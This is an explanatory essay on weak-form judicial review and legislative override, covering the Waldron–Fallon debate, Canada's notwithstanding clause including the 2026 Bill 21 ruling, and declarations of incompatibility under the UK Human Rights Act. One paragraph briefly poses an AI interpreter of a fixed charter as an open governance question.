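# Weak-form judicial review and legislative override of constitutional interpretation

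## What is weak-form judicial review, and what problem does it answer?

Judicial review of legislation is a court's power to decide whether a law conforms to a constitution or a bill of rights. Many countries give their courts this power, but they differ most over what follows when the judges find a conflict. In the United States, the courts refuse to apply the law, and because lower courts follow the ruling, the law becomes unenforceable in practice. In the United Kingdom, a court can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but the statute stays in force unless lawmakers change it. Constitutional scholars call the American kind strong-form judicial review because the ruling binds the legislature unless the constitution is amended or the court overrules its decision. The British kind is weak-form judicial review, in which a court rules on whether a law respects protected rights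 but the legislature may lawfully keep the law by ordinary or near-ordinary means.

*The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006), begins with a Massachusetts case that shows how firmly strong-form review can bind a legislature. In November 2003 the state's highest court held that limiting marriage to a man and a woman violated the state constitution. Legislators then considered a compromise that would create civil unions and ban discrimination against couples who entered them. Asked for their opinion, the judges answered in 2004 that this would not be enough. Unless the court changed its mind, opponents could overturn the ruling only by amending the state constitution.

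Entrenchment is the protection of a text against change by ordinary legislation, and it comes in degrees. Richard Fallon's *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008) describes the range. At the mild end, changing a rule might take fifty percent of the legislature plus two votes instead of plus one. Changing most of the United States Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Before 1808, the Constitution could not lawfully be amended at all to bar the slave trade.

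Legislative supremacy and judicial supremacy describe who has the last word in a country as a whole. Stephen Gardbaum's *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism* (2013) treats them as the two traditional options, which until recently were mutually exclusive. Legislative supremacy is called parliamentary supremacy where the legislature is a parliament. In the older Commonwealth form Gardbaum describes, there is no general bill of rights, the legislature creates and changes particular rights by ordinary statute, and courts cannot review statutes for infringing rights. Judicial supremacy, on Waldron's definition, exists where courts settle important issues for the whole political system, everyone else treats those settlements as absolutely binding, and the courts do not defer to the other branches' views. Waldron distinguishes this from whether review is strong or weak. A court might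 have the power to strike down laws in a country whose president and legislature still felt free to act on their own readings of the constitution in other matters.

### The counter-majoritarian difficulty

The standard objection to strong-form review is that unelected judges can defeat a law that the people's representatives have passed. Alexander Bickel, an American constitutional scholar, named this "the counter-majoritarian difficulty". When the Supreme Court strikes down a statute, he wrote, it "thwarts the will of representatives of the actual people". Bickel knew that legislatures reflect the majority's will imperfectly, but he still called judicial review "a deviant institution in the American democracy".

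Bickel's phrase describes a discomfort. Waldron tried to turn it into an argument with stated premises, free of American history and of anyone's feelings about particular decisions. His target is strong-form review of legislation only; he has no quarrel with courts that hold officials to the law. And the argument is conditional. It applies to a society in which four things are true:

- Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good working order, including a legislature that all adults have the right to elect.
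- Its courts are also in reasonably good order, and judges hold office on some basis other than representing voters.
- Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
- Those same people disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what the rights amount to.

Waldron's argument depends mainly on disagreement about rights. He has in mind questions such as abortion, affirmative action and the regulation of hate speech. Two people may both care about free speech, for example, and still disagree about a central case. A bill of rights bears on these questions but does not settle them, because each side can read its own position into the same broad words. The society therefore needs a procedure for reaching a decision. A rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights would not help, because people disagree about whether it does.

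One way to choose between courts and legislatures is to ask which is more likely to decide questions of rights correctly, but Waldron finds the evidence inconclusive. Judges have more protection from public anger, yet the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the internment of citizens of Japanese descent during the Second World War, and state and federal courts struck down some 170 labor statutes between 1880 and 1935. He also thinks that judges tend to argue about text, precedent and their own authority when they should be arguing about the moral question. In *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 American abortion decision, he finds only a few paragraphs on the moral issues in a fifty-page opinion. The House of Commons debated abortion in 1966 over about a hundred pages of the parliamentary record, and members who lost the vote paid tribute to the hearing they had received. But this compares only one debate with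 one judgment, and Waldron acknowledges that the Commons had lifted party discipline for that debate. The example shows that legislators can reason well about rights, but it is weak evidence that they usually do.

Waldron's other kind of reason concerns the process of deciding, and he thinks nearly all reasons of this kind favor the legislature. A citizen who has lost on some question of rights may ask why these particular people should decide for her, and why they should decide by simple majority. If a legislature decided, a fair answer is that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, and that majority voting gives each person's opinion as much weight as is compatible with giving everyone's equal weight. The answer is much weaker if nine justices decided. Elected politicians appointed them, which counts for something, but the justices don't represent anyone. They also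 settle their disagreements by majority vote, and no principle of political equality explains why a justice's opinion should count for one among nine when a citizen's counts for nothing. Because he finds the reasons about outcomes inconclusive and the reasons about process one-sided, Waldron concludes that the legislature should have the final say.

Defenders of judicial review often compare a constitution to the ropes with which Ulysses had his sailors bind him to the mast. On this view, the people bound themselves to certain principles, and judges merely enforce that commitment. Waldron replies that the people committed themselves to a form of words, not to any particular view of what the words entail, so once citizens disagree about the meaning, there is no earlier decision for judges to enforce. Another objection is that the majority may tyrannize the minority. Waldron accepts that this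 happens, and describes it as the case where the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights the vote concerns, as when white legislators outvote black legislators to preserve white privilege. His argument does not cover a society where this is normal, because such a society lacks the general commitment to rights that he assumes. Even there, he would want to know whether the judges share the majority's prejudice before giving them the decision.

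### Fallon's reply

In the main reply, Fallon grants for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights, but argues that wrongly allowing a law to infringe rights is worse than wrongly blocking a law. He draws an analogy to American federal criminal trials, where twelve jurors must agree on guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A majority vote on the balance of the evidence would be more accurate, but we use the stricter rule because we think convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. Fallon likewise thinks a law that may infringe fundamental rights should have to get past both the legislature and the courts.

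Suppose a legislature wrongly passes one in five of the bills that violate rights and wrongly rejects one in five of the harmless ones, and that courts make both mistakes at the same rate, independently of the legislature. If both bodies must approve a bill, only one rights-violating bill in twenty-five gets through, but the share of harmless bills that fail rises from 20 to 36 percent. Given equal numbers of each kind of bill, the total number of mistakes stays the same. Judicial review lets fewer rights violations through and blocks more harmless bills, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to violate a right than to protect one too generously.

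Fallon acknowledges that his argument depends on four premises. Courts must have a distinct perspective that lets them notice some dangers legislators miss, since a second veto would add nothing if both bodies made the same mistakes. Legislative action must be more likely than inaction to violate fundamental rights. Some rights must deserve more protection than others. And it must be possible to design a system in which overprotecting rights does less moral harm than underprotecting them. He guesses that all four hold in most Western liberal democracies but does not try to prove it. The premise about action and inaction seems the most vulnerable, because a court that strikes down a law protecting workers or minorities may itself be violating rights, as Waldron had already pointed out. Fallon accepts that his argument does not settle cases with fundamental rights on both sides. He tentatively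 suggests that in those cases courts either decline to go further or mark their decision as open to legislative override.

Fallon and Waldron both assume that there are reliable grounds for judging whether a decision about rights is correct, and Allan Hutchinson (2009) attacks this assumption. He argues that if we relax it, every argument about outcomes rests on an argument about process. This would hurt Fallon more than Waldron, because Fallon prefers one kind of error to another, and that preference requires some way of telling that an error has occurred.

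Waldron and Fallon disagree less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Waldron respects the argument that legislators cannot always foresee how a law will affect someone's rights and that citizens need a way to raise the matter afterwards, but he says it supports only weak-form review. He later approved of the British system on these grounds, comparing its judges to a "canary in the coalmine" in a passage that Aileen Kavanagh quotes in *Underuse of the Override* (2025). Fallon thinks that a healthy society needs only mild entrenchment, but he wants judicial decisions on fundamental rights to have some protection against ordinary legislation. One reason he gives is easy to miss if we assume a healthy society, as Waldron does. Founders may entrench judicial review while their politics are in good order because they cannot be sure that politics will stay that way.

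### Two definitions of the middle ground

Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional scholar, gave weak-form review its usual definition in the New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law (2004). The definition covers three versions. In the first, courts must interpret statutes consistently with protected rights where they fairly can. In the second, courts can also declare a statute inconsistent with those rights, but cannot enforce that judgment against the losing party, usually the government. In the third, courts can enforce their judgment, but the legislature can reinstate the law through a process easier than the usual constitutional amendment.

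Tushnet distinguishes weak-form from strong-form review by how easily a legislature can respond to a court's rulings. A court in a weak-form system may therefore give the legislature's opinion no weight, and a court in a strong-form system may defer to it in every case. Even a court with full power to strike down laws would be practising weak-form review if a simple parliamentary majority could amend the constitution in a single session. The system moves closer to the strong form if an amendment needs 60 percent, two-thirds, or majorities in successive sessions. Waldron looks at practice as well as formal powers. He counts Canada, where a legislature may pass a law "notwithstanding" certain constitutional rights, as a strong-form system because legislatures there seldom use the power.

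Gardbaum's "new Commonwealth model of constitutionalism", as defined in *Le nouveau modèle de constitutionnalisme du Commonwealth*, combines weak-form judicial review with mandatory political review, in which both the government and the legislature must examine a bill's effect on rights before and during its passage. A country whose legislature could overrule its courts but never checked its own bills for their effect on rights would have weak-form review without the new Commonwealth model. Tushnet (2019), in *Weak-Form Review*, recalls that he and Gardbaum noticed the development at about the same time, starting from the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Tushnet avoids the word "Commonwealth" because South Africa and some other Commonwealth countries chose the strong form, and he doubts that the common-law tradition explains the difference.

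The table lists the devices these systems use, with details from the Canadian, British and New Zealand provisions that Waldron and Kavanagh describe.

| Device | Who acts | When | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive duty: read statutes consistently with rights where possible | Courts | While deciding a case under the statute | If the judges find no consistent reading, the statute applies as written. If they find one, it stands until the legislature passes clearer words. |
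| Declaration of incompatibility or inconsistency | Courts | After the law is in force, in a case before them | The law stays in force, even against the person who won the declaration. |
| Override | The legislature | Before any ruling (pre-emptive) or after one (responsive) | The court's ruling stands. In Canada an existing override lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. |
| Ministerial statement on a bill's compatibility with rights | A minister in the United Kingdom; the Attorney-General in New Zealand | When the bill goes to parliament | Parliament may pass the bill anyway, whatever the statement said. |
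| Parliamentary scrutiny | Legislators, often in committee | Before and during the bill's passage | The bill can become law with its effect on rights unexamined, and any check falls to the courts afterwards. |

Canadian legislatures and the British Parliament both have the last word, but doing nothing after losing in court has opposite effects. In Canada, the law stays invalid unless the legislature publicly passes an act to restore it. In Britain, the law stays in force unless Parliament changes it, because, as Kavanagh points out, the burden of inertia falls the other way. Tushnet wondered from the start whether any such arrangement would remain between judicial and legislative supremacy.

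All these systems assume human judges and a text that a later majority, if large enough, can usually change. Suppose instead that the founders of a state or an institution write a charter meant to stay unchanged permanently or for a very long time, and give an AI system the power to interpret it with rulings that bind everyone. Bickel's difficulty applies here too, because no voter chose the interpreter. An elected body with the power to overrule the AI could correct it when it misread the charter. But that body could also set aside correct rulings it disliked, until the charter remained in force on paper but no longer decided anything. It is therefore an open question whether such a power would protect the charter or undermine it.

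## How does Canada's notwithstanding clause work?

Canada adopted the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms as part of its constitution in 1982. Courts can strike down laws that breach it. But section 33, the notwithstanding clause, lets the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature, by an ordinary majority vote, keep a law in force despite many of the Charter's rights.

In an ordinary Charter case, if a court finds that a law infringes a right, the government can still defend the law under section 1, which permits reasonable limits on rights that can be justified in a free and democratic society. Since *R v Oakes* (1986), the government has had to show that the law pursues a pressing and substantial objective and doesn't restrict the right more than that objective warrants. If it fails, the court strikes the law down. A legislature that uses section 33 doesn't need to justify the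 law in this way.

### What the legislature has to do

To use the clause, a legislature must pass a statute expressly declaring that the statute, or some provision of it, operates "notwithstanding" particular provisions of the Charter. A cabinet order is not enough, and neither is a declaration that a court has to infer from the law's purpose. Section 33 contains no express requirement that the legislature give reasons, pass the declaration by a special majority or wait for a court ruling.

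The declaration can cover only section 2 and sections 7 to 15. Section 2 protects freedom of conscience, religion, expression, peaceful assembly and association. Sections 7 to 14 protect life, liberty and security of the person, and the rights of people whom the state searches, detains or prosecutes. Section 15 guarantees equality. The declaration cannot cover the right to vote and to sit in a legislature (section 3), the right to move between provinces (section 6), official-language rights (sections 16 to 22), or the right of English- and French-speaking minorities to schooling in their own language (section 23). Section 28 guarantees the Charter's rights equally to men and women, and how it interacts with the declaration was uncertain until 2026.

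While the declaration is in effect, the law operates as if the named provisions were not in the Charter. Scholars disagree about whether this overrides the right itself or only a court's reading of it. The declaration lapses after five years, or sooner if the statute sets an earlier date. The law remains in force, but the named provisions apply to it again and courts can strike it down. The legislature may re-enact the declaration for another five years, as many times as it chooses. Because no Canadian legislature may normally sit for more than five years, voters usually get an election before each renewal.

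### The bargain of November 1981

Pierre Trudeau's federal government wanted to end the British Parliament's formal role in amending Canada's constitution, and to add a charter of rights that would bind both the federal and provincial governments. Eight of the ten premiers opposed his plan. In September 1981 the Supreme Court held that Trudeau could lawfully ask the British Parliament for these changes without their agreement, but that doing so would breach a constitutional convention requiring substantial provincial consent. So both sides had reason to compromise when they met in Ottawa that November.

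The western premiers had different reasons for wanting an override. Sterling Lyon of Manitoba, a Conservative, thought that legislatures should settle questions of rights and disliked the idea of an entrenched charter. Allan Blakeney of Saskatchewan, a social democrat, feared that judges would use the charter against economic and social legislation, as American courts had used their constitution against the labor statutes that Waldron counts. He also thought that a legislature might reasonably put a right the Charter leaves out, such as access to health care, ahead of one it lists. Peter Lougheed of Alberta could cite his province's 1972 Bill of Rights, which already allowed the legislature to pass a law notwithstanding its terms. Parliament had put the same device in the Canadian Bill of Rights, an ordinary statute, in 1960, and used it in 1970 for emergency powers after separatists in Quebec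 kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister.

On the night of 4 November, the federal justice minister, Jean Chrétien, worked out a deal with the attorneys general of Saskatchewan and Ontario, Roy Romanow and Roy McMurtry. The premiers would accept a charter, and Trudeau would accept an override and the provinces' preferred formula for amending the constitution. The federal side secured the five-year limit and exempted democratic, mobility and language rights from the override. Nine premiers agreed, but René Lévesque of Quebec did not. Quebec has since used the clause more than any other province.

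Chrétien presented the clause to the House of Commons that month as a safety valve, unlikely to be used except in uncontroversial circumstances. Romanow and McMurtry shared his view that it was for exceptional cases, and in 2018 the three men issued a joint statement describing it as a last resort. But the premiers had held out for the clause because they wanted legislatures to have the final say on important matters of policy, and they would not have had that say if using the clause were always considered improper. The constitution does not require that the clause be used rarely, and much of the later litigation has been about whether judges may impose such a condition.

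### Ford v Quebec

In 1982, soon after the clause took effect, Quebec's National Assembly passed a single act that added a standard declaration invoking the clause to every existing Quebec statute. Until late 1985, it routinely put the same declaration into new statutes. The government was protesting against a constitution it had not accepted, and had not identified any particular conflict between these laws and the Charter.

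The Supreme Court considered this practice in *Ford v Quebec* (1988), in which several businesses, including Valerie Ford's wool shop, challenged a Quebec law requiring commercial signs to be in French only. They argued that the standard declaration was invalid because it only listed section numbers. In their view, a legislature must say which rights it is overriding and connect them to the law in question, so that citizens can see what they are losing. Quebec's Court of Appeal had accepted a similar argument in 1985.

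The Supreme Court rejected it. A declaration is valid if it refers to the overridden provisions by number, and it may list all the provisions section 33 covers. One act may insert declarations into many statutes. The Court held that section 33 sets only requirements of form, and that judges have no basis for reviewing the merits of a legislature's decision to use it. The only other limit the Court found was that an override cannot be retroactive.

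The shopkeepers still won, because the declaration covering the rule on signs had lapsed. The Court struck down the rule as a breach of freedom of expression, but added that Quebec could justify a law requiring French to be markedly predominant. Within days the National Assembly passed a new law that kept outdoor signs in French only, and used section 33 to protect it. This was a responsive override in the strictest sense, because it followed a final ruling on the same subject. In 1993, as the override's five-year term was about to end, Quebec replaced the law with one that required French to predominate, which was roughly what the Court had suggested.

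*Ford* made section 33 very easy to use. A declaration must be express, so a government has to admit that it is using the clause, but the public learns little about why from a list of section numbers. The Court's reasoning is hard to fault as a reading of the text. If the federal ministers had wanted a legislature to give reasons or wait for a ruling, they could have bargained for wording that required it.

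### How often have legislatures used it?

Published counts put the number of times the clause has been invoked at 19, 22 or 24, while a 2026 count puts it at 26, including 12 since 2018. By the 2026 count, legislatures used the clause 14 times in its first 36 years and have used it more than three times as often per year since.

The number of times the clause has been used depends on how one counts. Quebec's act of 1982 could count as one use or as several hundred. A renewal could count as a new use, because the legislature must vote again, or as the continuation of an old one. Yukon included a declaration in a 1982 planning law that never came into force. In 2018, Ontario introduced a bill with a declaration to cut the size of Toronto's city council mid-election, then dropped it when an appeal court suspended the ruling that had prompted it. Alberta passed one act in 2025 that protected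 three laws. Quebec accounts for most of the early uses that people tend to forget, including pension laws that treated men and women differently and statutes providing for religious instruction in public schools.

The table lists the better-known uses and shows whether a court had already ruled.

| Law | Had a court ruled first? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, all existing statutes (1982) | No | The declarations lapsed in 1987 |
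| Saskatchewan, public employees' strike (1986) | Yes, but on a different law | The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1987 |
| Quebec, French-only outdoor signs (1988) | Yes, in *Ford* | Quebec replaced the law in 1993 |
| Alberta, marriage limited to opposite-sex couples (2000) | No | The declaration lapsed in 2005 |
| Saskatchewan, funding for non-Catholic pupils in Catholic schools (2018) | Yes | An appeal court reversed the ruling in 2020 |
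| Quebec, religious symbols, known as Bill 21 (2019) | No | Quebec renewed the override in 2024 |
| Ontario, election advertising by outside groups (2021) | Yes | The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2025 under section 3 |
| Quebec, French language, known as Bill 96 (2022) | No | The law remains in force |
| Ontario, education workers' strike (2022) | No | Ontario repealed the law within two weeks |
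| Saskatchewan, pupils' names and pronouns (2023) | A judge had suspended an earlier policy | An appeal is before the Supreme Court |
| Alberta, teachers' strike (2025) | No | The teachers went back to work |
| Alberta, three laws on transgender youth (2025) | A judge had suspended part of one law | The laws remain protected |

Only three of these twelve clearly responded to a court ruling on the same law or subject. Six were pre-emptive, and the other three fall in between because a court had ruled on a related law or granted only a temporary order. Including Quebec's forgotten statutes would increase the pre-emptive share.

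Legislatures that did wait for a court ruling often acted before it was final. In 1986 and 2018, Saskatchewan overrode the effect of lower-court decisions that higher courts later reversed, so it turned out not to need the clause. Ontario's abandoned 2018 bill also turned out to be unnecessary, because the Supreme Court eventually upheld the smaller city council. Requiring a court ruling before a legislature may use the clause would not prevent this unless the legislature also had to wait for the last appeal.

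The recent uses are also more visible. Mach (2026), in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, reports that governments used the clause only a handful of times between the late 1980s and 2018, but much more often after that, on matters such as strikes by education workers, medical care for transgender youth and pupils' pronouns. Public opposition has made a government retreat at least once. In 2022, Ontario used the clause to protect a law from the courts that imposed a contract on about 55,000 school support staff and banned them from striking. The government backed down after the staff walked out anyway and other unions threatened to join them.

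### Quebec's Bill 21

Quebec enacted the Act respecting the laicity of the State on 16 June 2019 ("laicity" translates *laïcité*, a strict form of state secularism). Section 6 bars certain public employees, including public-school teachers, police officers and government lawyers, from wearing religious symbols at work. Section 8 requires various officials and providers of public services to work with their faces uncovered. The National Assembly invoked the notwithstanding clause in the original Act, along with the equivalent clause in Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, a provincial statute.

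Teachers, religious and civil-liberties groups and the English Montreal School Board challenged the law. Since the override ruled out a direct claim under freedom of religion or equality, they had to look for rights it could not override. According to the law firm Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court upheld most of the law but held that the rule on face coverings could not apply to members of the National Assembly, because that breached section 3, and that parts of the law could not apply to English-language schools, because that breached section 23. The Quebec Court of Appeal upheld the section 3 ruling and reversed the one on schools.

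Seven Supreme Court judges heard the appeals over four days in March 2026, and the Court gave judgment on 27 November 2026. CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026) reports that the judgment runs to 532 pages, with four sets of reasons. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote for himself and Justices Suzanne Côté and Malcolm Rowe. Justices Nicholas Kasirer and Sheilah Martin each wrote alone, while Justices Andromache Karakatsanis and Michelle O'Bonsawin wrote together. No set of reasons had the support of four judges throughout, so the outcome on each question depends on how many judges agreed on that question.

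| Question | Yes | No | Not decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Quebec meet the formal requirements of section 33? | All seven | | |
| Are there limits on the clause beyond form? | Kasirer, Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Rowe | Martin |
| May courts declare that a law breaches rights despite a valid override? | Kasirer, Karakatsanis, Martin, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Rowe | |
| Should the Court make that declaration here? | Kasirer, Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Rowe, Martin | |
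| Can section 28 defeat an override? | Karakatsanis, Martin, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Kasirer, Rowe | |
| Does the law breach minority-language school rights? | Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin | Wagner, Côté, Kasirer, Rowe | Martin |
| Does the face-covering rule breach section 3 for members of the National Assembly? | All seven | | |

### Form and substance

Reports disagree on how many judges found the override valid. Lewandowski (2026), in *Loi 21 : la Cour suprême donne raison à Québec, sauf pour…*, reports that all seven judges accepted that Quebec could use the clause pre-emptively, and Torys likewise says the whole Court found the override valid. The Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), a plain-language summary prepared by court staff, lists only six judges as finding that Quebec had validly used its power, and leaves out Martin.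 NetNewsLedger's *Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec religious symbols law* (2026) also counts six. The likeliest explanation is that Martin agreed the declaration was in proper form but declined to decide whether the clause has other limits, so whether she is counted depends on what "valid" means.

Wagner followed *Ford*. According to CBA National's *La Cour suprême confirme la constitutionnalité de la Loi sur la laïcité* (2026), he reasoned that section 33 entrusts the decision to use the clause to legislatures, not courts. An override therefore needs no pressing objective, earlier judgment or substantive justification. Kasirer, Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin thought there must be some limits, and in particular that a legislature could not use the clause to permanently impair or extinguish a right, but they did not think Quebec had done so.

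This three-to-three split leaves *Ford* in place for now. It also leaves open a question about repeated renewals, since an override renewed every five years without end starts to look permanent. Quebec must next decide on renewal in 2029. Joe Ortona, chair of the English Montreal School Board, told CityNews that the board would now take its case to politicians and voters, after a lawsuit that had cost it about a million dollars.

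### Declarations of inconsistency

Bill 21 raised the further question, which *Ford* had not settled, of whether a court may still say that a law breaches the Charter when a valid override keeps the law in force.

Four judges thought a court may still declare that a law protected by an override breaches rights. In their view, an override suspends the usual consequences of a breach, but the right still exists and superior courts keep their jurisdiction to state the law. Karakatsanis argued that a declaration serves democracy by "informing citizens how their representatives have chosen to temporarily override rights and freedoms". Wagner, Côté and Rowe answered that a ruling with no effect on the law would draw courts into abstract or advisory questions. This worry has some merit, because the government would have to defend in detail a law that the court could not strike down. But when an override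 is pre-emptive, without a declaration there may be no ruling, and voters judging a renewal would have only the politicians' account of whether anyone's rights are at stake.

The Court made no declaration about Bill 21, however, even though four judges found that the law infringed the Charter and four thought that a court could formally say so. This was because of how Martin voted. She thought that section 28 made sections 6 and 8 of the law invalid, which left nothing for a declaration to do, but she said she would otherwise have made one. Since a majority rejected her reading of section 28, she could have accepted defeat on that point and voted on what remained, which would have produced four votes for a declaration. Instead she ended up voting with three judges who thought the Court had no power to make one.

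Commentators disagree about whether the four votes on jurisdiction bind lower courts. Mach treats the question as settled, and quotes lawyers who expect more challenges to overrides as a result. The constitutional lawyer Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the votes are binding. He points out that the judgment's summary of its holding lists only three judges as making a declaration, and describes them as dissenting in part. On his reading, only Kasirer directly faced the question, because the other three judges on his side would have struck the law down on other grounds. This seems too strict for Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin, who did declare breaches of sections 2 and 15. But it is a fair point about Martin, whose remarks on declarations were not necessary to her result, and without her there are only three votes.

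### Section 28 and equality between the sexes

Section 28 begins with the words "Notwithstanding anything in this Charter" and guarantees the Charter's rights and freedoms equally to male and female persons. Section 33 does not list section 28 among the provisions a legislature may override. The challengers argued that Bill 21 falls most heavily on Muslim women who wear headscarves, and that section 28 therefore prevents Quebec from using section 33 to shield the law.

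Karakatsanis, Martin and O'Bonsawin agreed and would have struck down sections 6 and 8. The other four judges held that section 28 only guides the interpretation of other rights and cannot invalidate a law by itself. Wagner also thought that the challengers' reading would rank protection against sex discrimination above protection against racial or religious discrimination, and he found no sign that the women's organizations that campaigned for section 28 had wanted that.

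In *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, the political scientist Macfarlane (2026) agrees with Wagner that section 28 is not a free-standing right, but thinks it still restricts what section 33 can do. His best evidence is the drafting history, which Wagner also sets out. An early draft of section 28 applied to everything in the Charter "except section 33", and the matching draft of section 33 allowed legislatures to override section 28 in cases of sex discrimination. Feminist organizations lobbied against both phrases and the drafters removed them. Macfarlane also observes that section 33 already creates a hierarchy of rights, because it covers only some of them.

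The drafting history seems to me the strongest argument on either side, since it is hard to see what the lobbying achieved if a legislature can still override sex equality. It does not settle the case against Bill 21 by itself, because the law's wording applies to men and women alike. A judge who accepted Macfarlane's reading would still have to decide whether a heavier burden on Muslim women in practice denies them rights "equally".

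### Rights beyond the override

The challengers' only outright win was on section 3. All seven judges held that the right to stand for election includes the right to sit and do the work of a member, and that a law which could prevent an elected person from doing so infringes section 3. The rule on uncovered faces therefore no longer applies to ordinary members of the National Assembly. Lewandowski notes that it still covers the justice minister and the Assembly's presiding officers when they act in those roles.

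The Supreme Court had used section 3 in the same way in March 2025, when it struck down the Ontario limits on election advertising that the 2021 override had protected. The list of rights that the clause cannot override, which the federal side secured in 1981, has therefore done more to restrain the clause than any argument about the clause's proper purpose. However, the list gives only narrow protection. It also includes section 23, but the claim about English-language schools failed because four judges found no proof that limits on hiring harmed the linguistic or cultural interests that the section protects.

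NetNewsLedger reports that Quebec's premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, welcomed the ruling as a victory for secularism and for Quebec's ability to make its own choices, while Prime Minister Mark Carney said his government would not use the override.

### The Saskatchewan appeal

The Supreme Court of Canada will return to declarations in *Government of Saskatchewan v UR Pride Centre for Sexuality and Gender Diversity*. In August 2023 Saskatchewan's government told schools to get a parent's consent before using a new name or pronoun for a pupil under 16. UR Pride, a Regina organization, sued, and a judge suspended the policy that September. In October the legislature put the policy into a statute and overrode sections 2, 7 and 15 of the Charter. The province then argued that the case was over. The judge disagreed, and in August 2025 Saskatchewan's Court of Appeal held that courts could still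 consider whether to make a declaration. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the province's appeal separately from the case on Bill 21.

Hartery says nine judges will hear the case in March 2027. Three of them will not have expressed a view on declarations, because Martin left the Court on 30 November 2026. Wagner, Côté and Rowe are against declarations and Kasirer, Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin are for them, so either side needs two of the remaining three for a majority. If the Court allows declarations, Canadian judges will have a power much like the one British judges have used since the Human Rights Act 1998 took effect.

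## What happens when a British court declares a law incompatible with human rights?

A declaration of incompatibility leaves the statute in force, so ministers and Parliament have to decide whether to change it. They usually have, although no British law requires them to.

The rights come from the European Convention on Human Rights, which the United Kingdom ratified in 1951. For decades, anyone who thought a British statute breached the Convention had to complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Human Rights Act 1998 has let British judges hear these claims since October 2000. As Kavanagh recounts, the Act's designers considered the Canadian combination of a strike-down and an override, but rejected it because they thought any judicial power to invalidate statutes would violate parliamentary sovereignty. Only the Westminster Parliament's statutes are protected in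 this way, and courts can strike down acts of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures that breach Convention rights.

### Reading a statute compatibly

Before considering a declaration, judges must read and apply the legislation compatibly with Convention rights "so far as it is possible to do so". Section 3 imposes this duty whether Parliament passed the legislation before or after 1998.

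*Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004) shows how far courts can go in reinterpreting a statute under section 3 of the Human Rights Act. Juan Godin-Mendoza had lived with his partner for almost thirty years when the partner, the tenant of their London flat, died in 2001. The Rent Act 1977 allowed a surviving spouse, or someone who had lived with the tenant "as his or her wife or husband", to take over a tenancy on favorable terms. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, had decided that this phrase excluded same-sex partners. Five years later, four of the five judges decided that the exclusion was discriminatory and that section 3 allowed them to read the same words as including same-sex partners.

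Lord Nicholls explained that judges could depart from a statute's clear meaning, and even from what Parliament intended, but could not adopt a meaning that conflicted with a fundamental feature of the legislation. Lord Millett agreed that the law was discriminatory, but thought that his colleagues had exceeded that limit and that Parliament should make the change.

The judges had been more cautious a year earlier in *Bellinger v Bellinger*. Elizabeth Bellinger, a transgender woman, wanted legal recognition of her marriage to a man, but the statute required a marriage to be between a male and a female. The judges thought recognizing a change of gender would raise too many questions for a court to settle in one case, such as what evidence to require. They instead declared the statute incompatible with human rights, and Parliament passed the Gender Recognition Act 2004. In 2021 a Northern Irish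 judge declared part of that Act incompatible too, because applicants had to prove they had a "disorder".

Unlike a declaration, a section 3 reading changes the law unless the legislature acts to reverse it, much as a Canadian ruling does. The number of declarations understates how much British judges have changed the law because it leaves out section 3 readings, which nobody officially counts.

### The declaration

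If no compatible reading is possible, the High Court or a court above it may declare the provision incompatible under section 4. The government has a right to be notified and can join the case to defend the law.

The best-known example is *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), often called the Belmarsh case after the London prison that held some of the claimants. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament allowed the home secretary to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of international terrorism and could not deport them, often because they risked torture at home. The government knew that this breached the right to liberty, so it also made a derogation, a formal suspension of a Convention right during a public emergency.

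In December 2004 eight of nine judges ruled against the government. Most of them accepted that there was an emergency. But British citizens could pose the same threat, and the government dealt with them without locking them up. The judges therefore thought that detaining only foreigners was disproportionate and discriminatory. They quashed the derogation order, which was not an act of Parliament, and declared the detention power itself incompatible with human rights.

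The declaration did not free anyone. The detention power would expire in March 2005 unless Parliament renewed it, and ministers decided to replace it. The Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 introduced control orders, which could impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors on any terrorism suspect, British or foreign. Parliament had accepted the ruling, and it responded in part by extending restrictions to citizens. In April 2006 a judge declared part of the new Act incompatible with the right to a fair hearing. That declaration was overturned on appeal, and in 2007 the House of Lords used section 3 of the Human Rights Act to read a guarantee of fairness into the 2005 Act.

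### Changing the law by order

Parliament can respond to a declaration with an ordinary act, but section 10 also provides a shortcut called a remedial order. Once the parties have finished or abandoned their appeals, a minister who sees compelling reasons can amend the statute by order. Ministers can also do this after the United Kingdom loses a case in Strasbourg.

A remedial order, the fast-track way to amend an incompatible law, takes at least four months in ordinary cases. Under Schedule 2 to the Human Rights Act, the minister must publish a proposed order for 60 days and report any comments. The minister then lays a draft before Parliament, and after another 60 days both Houses must approve it. In an urgent case the minister can make the order immediately, but it lapses unless both Houses approve it within 120 days. Ministers first used the power in 2001, after the Court of Appeal declared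 incompatible a rule that made detained psychiatric patients prove they no longer needed detention. The order reversed the burden of proof eight months after the declaration.

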